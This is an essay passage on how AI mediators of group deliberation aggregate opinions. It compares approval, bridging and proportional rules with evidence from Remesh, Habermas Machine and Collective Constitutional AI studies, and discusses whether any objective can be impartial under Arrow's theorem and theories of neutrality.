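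The guarantee can greatly reduce the total bridging score. Suppose 12 people form two groups of six and the slate has three places, so the guarantee covers any four people who approve the same statement. Each group has one statement that all its members approve and nobody else does. Three further statements are approved only by the same two people, one from each group. A bridging rule scores those three at 1/6 each and the groups' own statements at 0. It therefore selects the three, for a total of 1/2, and ten of the 12 people get nothing they approve. The guarantee requires both groups' own statements, which leaves room for only one of the others and reduces the total to 1/6, a factor of three.

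Under a bridging rule, meeting the guarantee can lower a slate's best possible score by a factor as large as the number of places, but no larger, because a slate that meets the guarantee can always include the single highest-scoring statement. Under a rule that counts approvals, the worst-case factor grows only with the square root of the number of places. For software that scores a comment's wording and ignores the votes, the factor has no upper limit, since the software might give almost no points to the statements that large groups need.

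The guarantee lowers a slate's total score less when people form a few uniform groups. If there are g groups, and each has a statement that all its members approve, then g statements satisfy the guarantee and the other places on a slate of k can go to the highest-scoring statements. The highest total score possible without the guarantee is then at most k/(k − g) times the highest possible with it. For two groups, that limit is 3 on a slate of three, 1.33 on a slate of eight and 1.11 on a slate of twenty.

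The price can stay low even when groups disagree with each other. Revel and colleagues simulated two camps with exactly opposite rankings, and the price stayed close to 1 as long as the members of each camp ranked the statements alike. It rose as rankings within each camp varied more, then fell again once they varied so much that large groups rarely agreed on anything and few people had a claim.

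Revel and colleagues then measured this loss on ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble, selecting eight comments for each question. They scored comments by approvals, by bridging, and with Google's Perspective API, software that rated each comment's text for qualities such as respect, curiosity and nuance.

| Score maximised | Slates that met the guarantee anyway | Average price | People left out, without and with the guarantee |
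|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 3 of 10 | 1.05 | 18%, 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 5 of 10 | 1.06 | 15%, 4% |
| Qualities of the text | 10 of 10 | 1.12 | 5%, 2% |

(The paper's text gives the last price as 1.18, but its figures for the ten questions average 1.12.)

Even these low prices overstate how much the guarantee lowers the score. Finding the best slate that meets the guarantee can take too much computation, so Revel and colleagues used a shortcut that lowers the score somewhat. All ten slates chosen for the qualities of their text already met the guarantee, so its true price there was exactly 1, and the shortcut caused the entire measured loss. A platform could avoid that loss by first checking whether its slate already meets the guarantee.

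The guarantee reduced total approvals by about 5 percent, but it cut the share of people who approved none of the statements from 18 percent to 5 percent. The total fell so little because one or two statements were enough to satisfy the guarantee on every question. Replacing two of eight statements with slightly less popular ones barely changes the total, yet the replacements may be the only statements that a sizeable minority approves. A designer who looks only at the total could conclude that the choice of objective hardly matters.

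### When do the objectives converge?

The two studies draw on the same Remesh dialogues, so the second does not independently confirm the first. But the overlap lets us check how much agreement among participants narrows the gap between rules. On the two questions that Hafid and colleagues class as controversial, the eight most popular comments in Revel and colleagues' study left out 16 and 25 percent of people, and the guarantee reduced this to 1 and 8 percent. On the four consensual questions, the most popular comments left out 10 to 15 percent, and the guarantee reduced this to between 0 and 4 percent.

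The guarantee therefore helped about 16 people in a hundred on the controversial questions and about 11 on the consensual ones. The choice of rule mattered less on the consensual questions, but it still mattered a good deal. "Consensual" means that many opinions had wide approval, and a slate of the eight most popular ones could still include none that some people approved of. The size of the difference between the two kinds of question is very uncertain, because only two questions were controversial.

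The rules did converge on one question, about what should guide university administrators in handling protests. A single comment was enough to satisfy every large group's claim. The most popular slate and the bridging slate both met the guarantee already, so imposing it required no trade-off and didn't change how many people they left out.

Rules that share an aim also perform similarly. Bakker and colleagues found no clear advantage for any of their welfare functions on its own measure. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) tested several proportional rules on real votes, including those from a participatory budget in Warsaw, and found that the rules with a formal guarantee needed similar amounts of voting data to meet it. The paper suggests that real votes like these may be too easy a test to distinguish between reasonable rules. This caution seems right, because Caiata, Armstrong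 and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, found that how often a rule breaks a fairness standard depends heavily on the population of voters.

In *Habermolt*, changing the candidate statements mattered much more than changing how the system counted rankings. To measure representativeness, the two language-model judges compared each method's statement with one that a single model had written from all the opinions. The statement chosen by the Schulze method won 62 percent of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93 percent from the other. The statement chosen by a different count of the same rankings won 57 and 88 percent. When that second method chose among 15 candidates written by one model, its choice won only 24 and 36 percent. The comparison is imperfect because users' agents had built up the original candidates over several weeks, but a designer who focuses only on the voting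 rule may overlook a larger influence on the result.

The choice of objective probably matters little when one statement satisfies nearly everyone, somewhat more when many statements are popular but have overlapping supporters, and most when people are divided and the slate has few places. A longer slate can satisfy two opposed camps and still have room for whatever else the designer values. Revel and colleagues' bound for uniform groups applies only when there are more places than groups, so it never applies to a mediator that publishes a single statement.

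### How many factions can one statement reach?

A single text can still cover several factions if its wording reflects their different concerns. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with the AI agents that represented Swiss lawmakers. In each of five rounds, a mediator wrote four short statements for a party and the agents rated them. The mediator adopted the statement with the highest average rating and used the agents' criticisms to write the next four. Gudiño-Rosero compared the share of factions that these statements covered with the share covered by the party's press release on the same proposal.

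The test included six parties and 12 proposals put to popular vote. After five rounds, the mediator's statements covered more factions than the press release in 47 of 62 cases, counting only statistically significant differences. The results were best for The Centre and the Liberals (9 of 10 each) and worst for the small Evangelical People's Party (3 of 7).

This does not show that choosing by average rating protects factions. The coverage figure averages all four statements in a round, including the three the mediator rejected, so it mostly reflects how well the language model writes. The selection rule affects the figure only through statements adopted in earlier rounds. Press releases are also a weak baseline, because parties write them to persuade voters and project unity.

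The agents' ratings are another weak point. Gudiño-Rosero compared them with ratings based on the same lawmakers' parliamentary speeches about the same proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. When the speech-based ratings replaced the agents', the Liberals' result fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7, while The Centre's held up at 6 of 7.

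Giving each faction its own mediator, and using the factions' statements to produce the party's, increased coverage for the Greens and The Centre but reduced it for the other parties tested. A statement can also cover a faction without showing that the faction exists. For example, The Centre opposed an initiative to create a national climate fund, and the mediator's statement for the party called climate protection an important goal before rejecting the fund. Members who cared about the climate might recognise their view, but a voter could not tell whether the party was divided. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that higher coverage can hide disagreements that voters need to see.

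### Every measure favours some rules

Hafid and colleagues chose their measures first and included a rule designed to do well on each, so the bridging rule was bound to score best on agreement across groups, and the variety rule on coverage. The tests by Chooi and colleagues and by Blair and Larson likewise used measures that matched one rule's aim. Such tests are useful for measuring how far the other rules fall short, but they can't establish which shortfall matters.

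Among the hundred people, a slate of the three most popular statements, S1, S2 and S3, gets 136 approvals but leaves seven people with nothing they approve. A slate of S1, S3 and S4 gets only 100 approvals but leaves nobody out. Someone who thinks each approval should count will prefer the first slate, and someone who thinks each person should have something they approve will prefer the second. Both Remesh studies measure the share of people left out, which fits the second view. By this measure, a person who approves one statement out of eight is represented just as fully as a person who approves all eight.

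Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) ran into the same problem in *Rules Before Oracles*, when they simulated a poll in which a published rule decides which arguments each voter reads first. As long as every simulated author gave reasons, their rule covered no more of the available reasons than a random selection did. But it put a wide range of reasons nearer the top of the list, and the arguments it showed had 3.3 times as much support. They conclude that coverage alone was a poor test. That may be right, but someone who wants voters to see as many reasons as possible, in any order, could reasonably keep the random selection.

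Asking people which result represents them avoids some of this, because the judgement comes from them rather than from a formula. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Venkat in 2024, in which a nationally representative sample saw different summaries of a consultation. People felt better represented by a summary from a social choice method than by the one from Polis. But the trial measures perceived acceptance, and a summary could make most readers feel represented while misreporting a small group.

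### What old votes cannot show

Most of these comparisons are offline, meaning they apply new rules to opinions and votes collected earlier. In a live deliberation, the rule would affect what people say next. People who see their view on the first slate may relax and compromise, while those who don't may object or leave. People who return may learn what kind of statement wins and write accordingly. A rule that scores well on old votes could therefore do better or worse in live use. Hafid and colleagues warn that live results may differ. Revel and colleagues give the same warning and call for experiments that assign real users to different rules.

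The votes also depend on how organisers run the process. Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers influenced the results through the statements they started with, the new ones they accepted and the people they invited. Participants voted on more statements when the total seemed short enough to finish. An offline test treats all of this as fixed, so it cannot show whether a different objective would have attracted different people or drawn out different opinions.

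Simulated participants do not fill the gap. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, used language models to reword policy proposals so that more groups would accept them. The selected rewording raised simulated agreement, but the simulation had matched real opinion poorly. When real people were then shown a reworded proposal, 58.1 percent agreed with it. Nobody had asked a comparable group about the original wording at the same time, so the figure cannot show whether the rewording helped.

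A convincing test would randomly assign similar groups to mediators that differ only in their objective, then record what the groups write, who stays and what they finally accept. Venkat's trial used random assignment, but its participants judged finished summaries and did not deliberate under the rules that produced them.

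## Can any objective be impartial?

Someone who calls a mediator's objective impartial could mean any of four things:

- It treats persons alike. If two people swapped ballots, the result would stay the same.
- It treats statements alike. If everybody swapped two statements on their ballots, those statements would trade places in the result.
- It treats groups alike, so that each camp has the same influence.
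- It treats rival theories of legitimacy alike, so that it doesn't favour majoritarians over supporters of power-sharing or proportional representation.

Many ordinary voting rules treat all persons equally and all statements equally. An objective that treated all theories of legitimacy equally would be much more valuable, because a designer could choose it without taking a side in the disputes about majority rule, bridging and proportionality.

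### Persons, statements and groups

Here is what five rules for choosing a single statement do with the hundred people.

| Rule | Winner | Treats persons alike | Treats statements alike | Treats named groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | S1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schulze method | S1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | S2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Veto core, with the four statements equally likely | S2 | Yes | Yes | No |
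| Highest minimum approval across groups | S2 | No | Yes | Yes |

Every rule except the last treats all persons equally and all statements equally, yet two of these four rules select S1 and two select S2. A designer who insists on both kinds of equality still has to choose among the four rules. May's theorem settles that choice in favour of majority rule only when there are two statements, and a language model can always write more.

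Treating all statements equally can also mean ignoring morally relevant differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with two people, Peter and Paul. In one case, Peter is very rich and Paul is destitute, and a proposal would move a little of Peter's money to Paul. In the other, their fortunes are reversed, so the same transfer would take money from a destitute Peter and give it to a very rich Paul. In both cases, Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. A rule that uses only their preferences must give the same answer in both cases, although most people would see a large moral difference between them. A mediator that selects statements from an approval matrix has the same limitation.

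Tessler and colleagues argue that when a mediator predicts people's ballots, treating people alike requires predictions that are equally accurate for everyone, as well as a fair count. They suggest that a system could use a range of possible preferences for each person instead of one best guess, to account for predictions being less certain for some people than for others. This would help when the model is uncertain, but not when it makes confident, wrong predictions about people who write in an unusual way.

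Treating groups equally can conflict with treating people equally, because when groups have equal weight, a person's vote has more influence in a small group than in a large one. A designer could avoid this by weighting groups by size, but a supporter of power-sharing would say the groups are then no longer equal.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Perhaps some further conditions of fairness would narrow the field to a single rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that one attractive set of conditions narrows it to nothing. The theorem is about rules that turn each person's ranking of some fixed alternatives into a ranking for the group, with ties allowed. Its five conditions are as follows:

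1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, never a cycle in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever everybody else prefers.
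5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of any two alternatives depends only on how each person orders those two.

Arrow's theorem states that when there are more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions.

The Borda count meets the first four conditions, so it must violate independence. In the example, it ranks S2 above S1 by 200 points to 156. Suppose everybody in groups B and C moved S2 from second place to third, still above S1. Nobody's preference between S1 and S2 would have changed, but S2 would drop to 152 points, below S1. The Schulze method also violates independence. Deciding every pair of statements by majority vote satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle.

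Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, go too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Arrow called the conditions "value judgments" and recognised that a rule need not always satisfy them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that independence in particular has had little defence. This condition prevents a rule from using information that may well be relevant, such as whether a voter places two candidates next to each other or at opposite ends of the list.

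There are also several ways around the theorem. A mediator could collect ratings as well as rankings, although this brings back the problem of whether one person's 5 means the same as another's. Or the preferences may have a structure that prevents cycles. Suppose residents are choosing between limits of 20, 25 and 30 mph, and each person likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. But paragraphs of text, unlike speed limits, can seldom be ordered along a single scale.

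Another possible way out is to require less than a full ranking, since a mediator often needs only a winner. One version keeps strict preferences consistent but lets the group prefer A to C while being indifferent between A and B, and between B and C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some set of people a veto over the group's preferences. If the rule also treats people alike, everyone has a veto, so one objector in a hundred could stop the group from preferring any statement to another.

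For mediators, then, Arrow's theorem shows only that a designer can't have every reasonable-sounding property at once. Deciding which to give up is a judgement about what matters in a collective decision. The theorem doesn't show that every objective is unfair, or that all objectives are equally good. Equal treatment of persons isn't even one of its conditions, since ruling out a dictator is a much weaker demand.

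### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers similarly argue about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) distinguishes several versions of neutrality. Neutrality of justification requires that the state's basic reason for a policy not depend on judging one way of life better than another. Neutrality of effects requires that the policy not be expected to help some ways of life more than others.

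A designer can often give neutral reasons for an objective. A designer who picks the Schulze method because it copes well with duplicate statements has made no judgement about speed limits. But under that method S1 wins, and 48 people get the statement they ranked last. Under the veto core, the effects would have fallen on different people.

Neutral reasons are not always enough to make a policy neutral. Patten's example is a government that gives the majority's religion official status to make citizens respect the state more, without believing that the religion is true. The reason is neutral between religions, but most people would say that the policy isn't. Residents who lose every vote could make much the same complaint about a council that chose majority rule only because it was simple to explain.

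Neutral effects, however, are unattainable. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought them impossible because institutions inevitably bias the social climate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* observes that defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a moderate position is still a political position, and that doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. A mediator therefore can't become neutral by writing a statement halfway between two camps or by declining to publish one.

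Patten prefers a third version, neutrality of treatment, under which the state helps or hinders rival ways of life equally, even if some then flourish and others don't. A mediator could follow this by giving everyone the same space to write, predicting everyone's ballots equally well and counting all ballots the same way. This standard is sensible for opinions about the speed limit, but it doesn't determine which objective to use, because people disagree about whether equal help is owed to each person or to each group.

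Neutral justification has the same problem at this level. A designer can defend majority rule without mentioning speed limits, but the defense has to include something like "each person's ballot should count the same, however strongly they feel." That is already a view about legitimacy, and a supporter of bridging thinks it is incomplete. So an objective's justification can be neutral between opinions on the topic, but it is hard to see how it could be neutral between theories of legitimacy. Several proposals try to avoid this problem.

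### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance is the best-known device for choosing rules impartially. People imagine choosing without knowing who they will turn out to be, so they can't favour themselves. If everyone would choose the same rule from that position, perhaps the rule doesn't depend on anyone's prior theory of legitimacy.

But the device led Harsanyi to favor maximizing average welfare and Rawls to favor giving priority to the worst-off. Harsanyi assumed the chooser had an equal chance of becoming each person, while Rawls denied that choosers could rely on such probabilities.

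In the social welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues used, the disagreement is about the value of α, which measures aversion to risk. For a person with an equal chance of becoming each member of a group, the formula's result, W, is the score they would accept for certain in place of that gamble. The higher α is, the more the person fears the worst outcome. The divisive statement (7, 7, 7, 1) beats the compromise (5, 5, 5, 5) until α reaches just under 0.5, above which the compromise wins. The veil of ignorance does not determine α. Harsanyi could reply that a proper measure of welfare already includes people's attitudes to risk, so the average is correct, but a seven-point scale of agreement with a paragraph is not such a measure.

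The design of the veil matters too. Suppose someone behind it wants the best chance of approving the published statement.

| What the person assumes | Chance of approving S1 | Chance of approving S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being each of the hundred people | 52% | 50% |
| Equal chance of being in each of the three groups | 33% | 50% |

The first assumption favours S1 and the second favours S2. Whoever sets up the thought experiment has to decide whether persons or groups are the basic unit, and majority rule and bridging differ on that question.

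Patten also discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection that Rawls's version presupposes a liberal, individualistic idea of a good life, in which the best anyone can hope for is to pursue their own path without interference. Other philosophers have disputed this. But a similar worry applies to mediators, because a chooser who cares only about liking the final text has no reason to ask whether people exchanged arguments before they voted. A deliberative theorist would think that exchange essential.

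The veil does remove one kind of bias, since a driver behind it can't support a rule just because drivers are in the majority. But it leaves open how much risk to accept, whom the chooser might become and what the chooser should care about.

### Drawing the rule by lot

If no argument can settle which theory is right, an organiser could choose one of several rules at random, giving each the same chance. The organiser then couldn't pick the rule that gave a convenient answer. This differs from Blair and Larson's lottery, which chooses between statements after a single theory has set the odds.

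The result of a random draw depends on which rules are included. With the five rules in the earlier table, S1 has a 40 percent chance of winning and S2 has 60 percent. If the organiser adds plurality and instant runoff, which also pick S1 because 52 people rank it first, S1's chance rises to 57 percent. Four of the seven rules could then be considered versions of majority rule, so the organiser might instead give each theory one entry, however many rules it has inspired. Someone would still have to decide how many theories there are and whether the Borda count belongs to the majoritarian one.

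A draw also favours people who think an equal chance is a good enough reason to accept a result. Estlund's complaint about flipping a coin applies here too, because an instrumentalist who believes one rule gives better results has no reason to leave the choice of rule to luck. After the draw, the group still has a statement chosen by one rule, which supporters of other rules may think illegitimate. A draw makes the most sense when everyone accepts all the candidate rules and the main fear is that the organiser will rig the choice.

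### Publishing several results

A mediator could report the results of several rules instead of picking one. It could report that S1 has the most approvals, that S2 has the widest support across groups, and that a slate of S1, S3 and S4 gives everyone something they approve. Readers would learn more about the hundred people from this than from any single result. If all the rules picked the same text, readers would also know that the result didn't depend on the disputed choice between rules.

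This resembles reasonable pluralism, one of eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose for approximating neutrality in AI systems. The technique, whose name they take from Rawls, is to present all the reasonable views on a question. They note that people disagree about which views are reasonable, that a long list can overload readers, and that presenting views side by side can make a weak one seem as credible as a strong one.

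The same drawbacks apply to a list of rules. A mediator can't report the result of every possible rule, so someone must decide which to include. The order and labels also matter. Readers will probably react differently to "the majority's choice" and "the statement that 48 people ranked last", although both describe S1.

As with a slate, a council that needs one text can still pick the result it already wanted. This may not matter much for a report on public opinion, but for a joint demand or an instruction to an official, it only postpones the problem of choosing one text.

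### Accepting only what every rule supports

A stricter proposal is to publish a statement as the group's view only if every rule picks it. Nobody could then complain that the result came from someone else's theory. This is likely to work for a nearly unanimous group, but it fails for the hundred people because the rules in the table disagree. Someone must also decide first whether the result should be a single statement or a slate, since the proposal provides no way to compare the two.

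An organiser could relax the test by requiring only that a statement come within 5 percent of the best score on approvals, come within 5 percent of the best score on lowest approval in any group, and not be blockable by any coalition. S2 passes, because its 50 approvals are about 96 percent of S1's 52. With a 3 percent margin, no statement would pass. The size of the margin is therefore another contestable choice, and so is what happens when no statement passes. If the old speed limit then stays in force, the test favours people who prefer that limit.

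Dietrich (2005) gives a less demanding version in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*. Each person names the rule they judge to be right, and the group adopts the option that the most people's rules select. In Dietrich's example, 30 people are electing one of four candidates. Fourteen judge plurality to be the right rule, 8 the Borda count, and 8 the Hare system (instant runoff). Candidate 1 wins under plurality and candidate 2 wins under the other two rules, so the group chooses candidate 2 by 16 to 14. If the group had first voted on which rule to use, plurality would have won, and candidate 1 would have been elected.

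This is a clever way to respect disagreement about rules, since people can reach the same decision for different reasons. It also avoids an endless series of votes about how to vote. But Dietrich makes clear that it assumes the group already agrees on a list of permitted rules, that everyone has one rule they think is right, and that they report it honestly rather than naming whichever rule helps their favourite option. Dietrich suggests collecting people's views about rules before a particular decision comes up, which would make it harder to pick a rule strategically.

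The method is also harder to justify for AI mediators. Dietrich defends it only for cases where nobody should assume in advance how similar the options are, but statements written by a language model are often similar. If three rules pick slightly different wordings of one compromise, the method counts them as three separate options, and a statement with less support could win. Merging similar texts would solve this, but someone would have to decide when two texts mean the same thing.

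The method also rests on what Dietrich calls procedural autonomy, the premise that a group's own views about rules should determine how it decides. Dietrich treats this as an assumption and mentions reasons to reject it, including that people may know too little about voting rules or may prefer undemocratic ones. Someone who thinks majority rule is right regardless of what the group believes will also reject the premise.

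### Agreeing on the procedure

People often accept a result they dislike because they agree with how the group reached it. Tessler and colleagues call this "meta-consensus" and mention it as one form common ground could take. Niemeyer and Dryzek use the term for agreement on which values, beliefs and options deserve consideration. In both senses, a group agrees about the framework of a dispute but still disagrees about the answer.

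If the residents agree on a voting rule before anyone knows what it will select, they have a strong reason to accept the result because they chose the rule themselves. Their actual agreement is a stronger reason than the hypothetical agreement of someone behind a veil of ignorance. But Dietrich points out that agreeing to use a procedure is different from agreeing that it is right. A resident may go along with majority rule only because the council would otherwise decide alone.

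Niemeyer and Dryzek's version can help in a different way. List's *Two Concepts of Agreement* starts from results in social choice theory that show how hard it is to combine conflicting views, and considers what kinds of agreement could help. If residents agree that their dispute is about how to trade speed against safety, their preferences may line up from slowest to fastest, as Black's theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites List and Dryzek's argument that deliberation can give preferences more of this structure, and a later study that found evidence that it sometimes does.

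This gets rid of cycles without anyone having to agree on the right speed. The group still has to choose between rules, because the middle voter's favourite wins only if the group accepts majority rule. Agreement about what a dispute is about can also leave people out. A parent who wants the school road closed to cars can't express that view on a scale from 20 to 30 mph.

Why agreement on a procedure should count is still contested. Someone who believes in consent would say that agreement makes the procedure legitimate. An instrumentalist would say that a group can agree on a bad procedure, and a defender of minorities would ask how many people had to agree. Requiring unanimity gives every participant a veto over the rules, while requiring a majority assumes majority rule, which the minority may be disputing.

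### Does a language model without a rule escape the choice?

A designer could instead leave out the voting rule and ask a language model to "write a statement that fairly represents the group". Then nobody would have chosen between the average and the minimum, or between majority rule and bridging.

But like Revel and Pénigaud's AI Reflectors, the model would still give some views more room than others. If 52 people want one thing and 48 want another, it might report the majority's position, describe the split, or look for something they share. Its training affects which it does, and the people who trained it probably weren't thinking about this group or about theories of legitimacy. The resulting default can favour one side. In Chooi and colleagues' results on abortion, what a model presented as common ground suited progressive groups much better than conservative ones.

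Telling a model to be neutral doesn't solve the problem either. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) details such instructions for an AI guide that helps people think through a policy. The guide must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the person's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. These limits are reasonable for a guide that talks to one person at a time, but they don't cover how to combine a hundred people's views. The ban on making people less extreme would also be odd for a mediator meant to find common ground.

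An unstated objective is harder to examine than a stated one. With the Schulze method, anybody who has the ballots can repeat the count, work out which changes would have altered the result, and say exactly what they object to. With a prompted model, they would have to infer its behaviour from experiments. They could give it the same opinions in a different order, or change the balance from 52–48 to 48–52 and see whether the text changed accordingly. Fisher and colleagues note that because a model's output varies, it could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular case, which matters to a group that uses it only once. A new version of the model might also behave differently under the same prompt.

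Tessler and colleagues warn that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce, and give this as a reason for building an explicit voting rule into the Habermas Machine. The machine is still only partly open to inspection, since its first-stage ballots are predictions. They propose showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes. A prompted model could also explain its choices, but its explanation might not describe how it arrived at the text.

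### Why AI-written statements can seem impartial

Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine trials perceived the machine's statements as more impartial than those written by people acting as mediators. This could be an advantage. A machine faces no social pressure to favour one side, and people may be readier to consider a compromise if they don't suspect its author of having a stake in the dispute.

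In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls perceived impartiality a strength but also a risk, since participants who regard the machine as an objective arbiter may read its writing less critically. Sætra also asks whether people would judge the same words differently if they thought a human had written them. If so, some of the perceived impartiality comes from the author's identity rather than the text.

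Participants also cannot easily judge whether an objective is impartial. They see one or a few statements, but not the ones the system discarded or what it would have chosen if they had belonged to a different group. In Bakker and colleagues' experiment, group members whose opinions the system used could not tell that it had left out someone else's. A statement that politely mentions both sides can sound balanced whatever rule selected it.

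How a decision is presented can change how legitimate it seems, even to people who disagree with it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people on policies such as the minimum wage. Some used an interactive display that placed other participants according to their predicted support for a policy, and heard recorded clips of people with different views describing their experiences. Every participant encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more than the others did.

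Hearing why others disagree is a good reason to think better of a process, and deliberative theorists would want people to have that opportunity, so it would be unfair to dismiss the higher ratings as the result of a trick. But the ratings can't show that the decision rule was impartial, because the display didn't make the rule any fairer.

Knowing that an AI wrote a text doesn't always make people trust it more. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups of senior and junior members making business decisions. In one condition, an AI system passed on the views of minority members. The majority discounted these messages because they seemed non-human, and the minority members felt ignored. Across all conditions, 80 percent of the groups' final decisions matched the senior members' preferences. The AI's apparent lack of a personal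 stake may have helped in the Habermas Machine trials, but it seems to have made the messages easier to disregard in this study.

Palomo Hernández objects to the claim that the machine can overcome a mediator's bias, because "bias" has more than one meaning. In a narrow sense, a biased system predicts or represents people's views inaccurately. In a broader sense, bias is whatever is undesirable in society. A machine that reproduced a group's opinions perfectly would be unbiased in the narrow sense, but it could still pass on the group's prejudice against outsiders. Palomo Hernández thinks political theorists should ask which idea of the public good the design contains rather than whether the machine is neutral.

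### Is partial impartiality enough?

Impartiality may require only that a rule be applied equally, even if the rule itself isn't neutral. A football referee is impartial if they apply the offside rule in the same way to both teams, although the rule hurts teams that would like to leave a striker beside the opponents' goal. Similarly, a mediator could apply one published rule equally to everyone's ballots, even though a different rule would have suited some people better.

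Two philosophical arguments support this. Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues rely on this to argue that approximations are worth pursuing even though complete neutrality is impossible. Patten argues that neutrality doesn't need a neutral foundation. The people who write a constitution may protect all speech equally because they agree with Mill that open debate reveals the truth, and the protection is still neutral even though their reason isn't. A council that believes residents deserve an equal say can likewise have a good reason to treat their ballots alike, without first proving that every theory of democracy agrees.

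Even partial impartiality prohibits an organiser from secretly dropping someone's opinion, choosing the rule after seeing which statement each rule would select, or using a reward model that works well only for fluent writers. These abuses are probably a greater danger in practice than the choice between two defensible voting rules. The organiser can prevent many of them by fixing the objective before anyone submits an opinion, testing the reward model's predictions on different kinds of people, and reporting when another reasonable rule would have given a different answer.

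The main difficulty is the resident who loses every time under a rule that treats all ballots alike. It is true that the count was fair, but this person's complaint is about the rule. Patten's view is more helpful here than the comparison with a referee. Patten thinks neutrality is a weighty reason that others can sometimes outweigh, and that a state wrongs people if it disadvantages them without properly considering its reasons to be neutral. On this view, the council may keep majority rule or give the minority extra protection, but it has to be able to explain its choice to the losing side.

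That standard is demanding. Under it, the council may say that it counted every ballot the same way and that S1 had the most approvals, but not that S1 is the neutral view of the town, because S2 would have won under other rules that treat everyone's ballots just as equally.

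## Who is entitled to choose the objective?

Every objective favours some theories of legitimacy over others, so a resident who dislikes the council's published statement can fairly ask who chose the mediator's objective. For most existing systems, the developers did. Google DeepMind's researchers chose the average for their 2022 system and the Schulze method for the Habermas Machine. The makers of Polis wrote its scoring formula, and Twitter replaced majority rule with bridging in Community Notes.

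Users of *Habermolt* can edit nearly everything their AI agents produce, including opinions, rankings, statements and the stored account of the user's views. But the developers fixed the Schulze method and the single-statement format, which are not listed among the things users can revise. Palomo Hernández similarly complains that participants in the Habermas Machine trials had no way to contest the system's procedures.

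Sometimes no person chooses the objective, and a language model settles it by default. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du gave three models from 2026 the ratings of two people who had to pick one of five options together. The key cases were those where the option with the highest total rating was not the one that left the less satisfied person best off. When the request didn't mention who should choose between these two objectives, the models simply recommended an option in 93 to 98 percent of cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models almost never did so, and instead explained which option each objective would lead to and asked the users which objective they wanted.

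So it is easy to get a model to return the choice to its users, at least when there are two of them and the request is made on behalf of both. When told to use their own judgement, all three models made a recommendation every time, but they differed in how often they favoured the higher total. A council that leaves the rule to "the AI" is therefore choosing one, probably unknowingly, when it chooses a supplier.

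### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known attempt to involve the public in such decisions concerns the behaviour of AI itself. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write one. On a version of Polis, 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

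About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

The researchers designed the process by which participants chose among principles. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275. After ranking these with the Polis formula, which multiplies together the estimated approval rates in each opinion group, they needed a cut-off.

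Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the 95 highest-scoring public statements. The lowest score included was 0.723, which requires about 85 percent approval in each of the two opinion groups. A principle with 90 percent approval in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. If Anthropic's own document had been a little longer, that principle might have become part of the public's constitution.

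Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that training would work and the comparison would be fair. Those are good reasons for an experiment, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement a principle needs before it can count as the public's, which a participant would presumably care about. The researchers also let the model resolve conflicts between principles, although they think such trade-offs need much more human input.

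Since neither group's approval rate can exceed 100 percent, a principle needed at least 72 percent in each group, and many principles with a comfortable overall majority must have failed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process lacks the formal guarantees that social choice theory could supply. It adds that when researchers treat a constitution as given, a company board may often have written it. A vote by 1,002 people, even under a rule they didn't choose, is a real improvement on that.

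### Five claims to the choice

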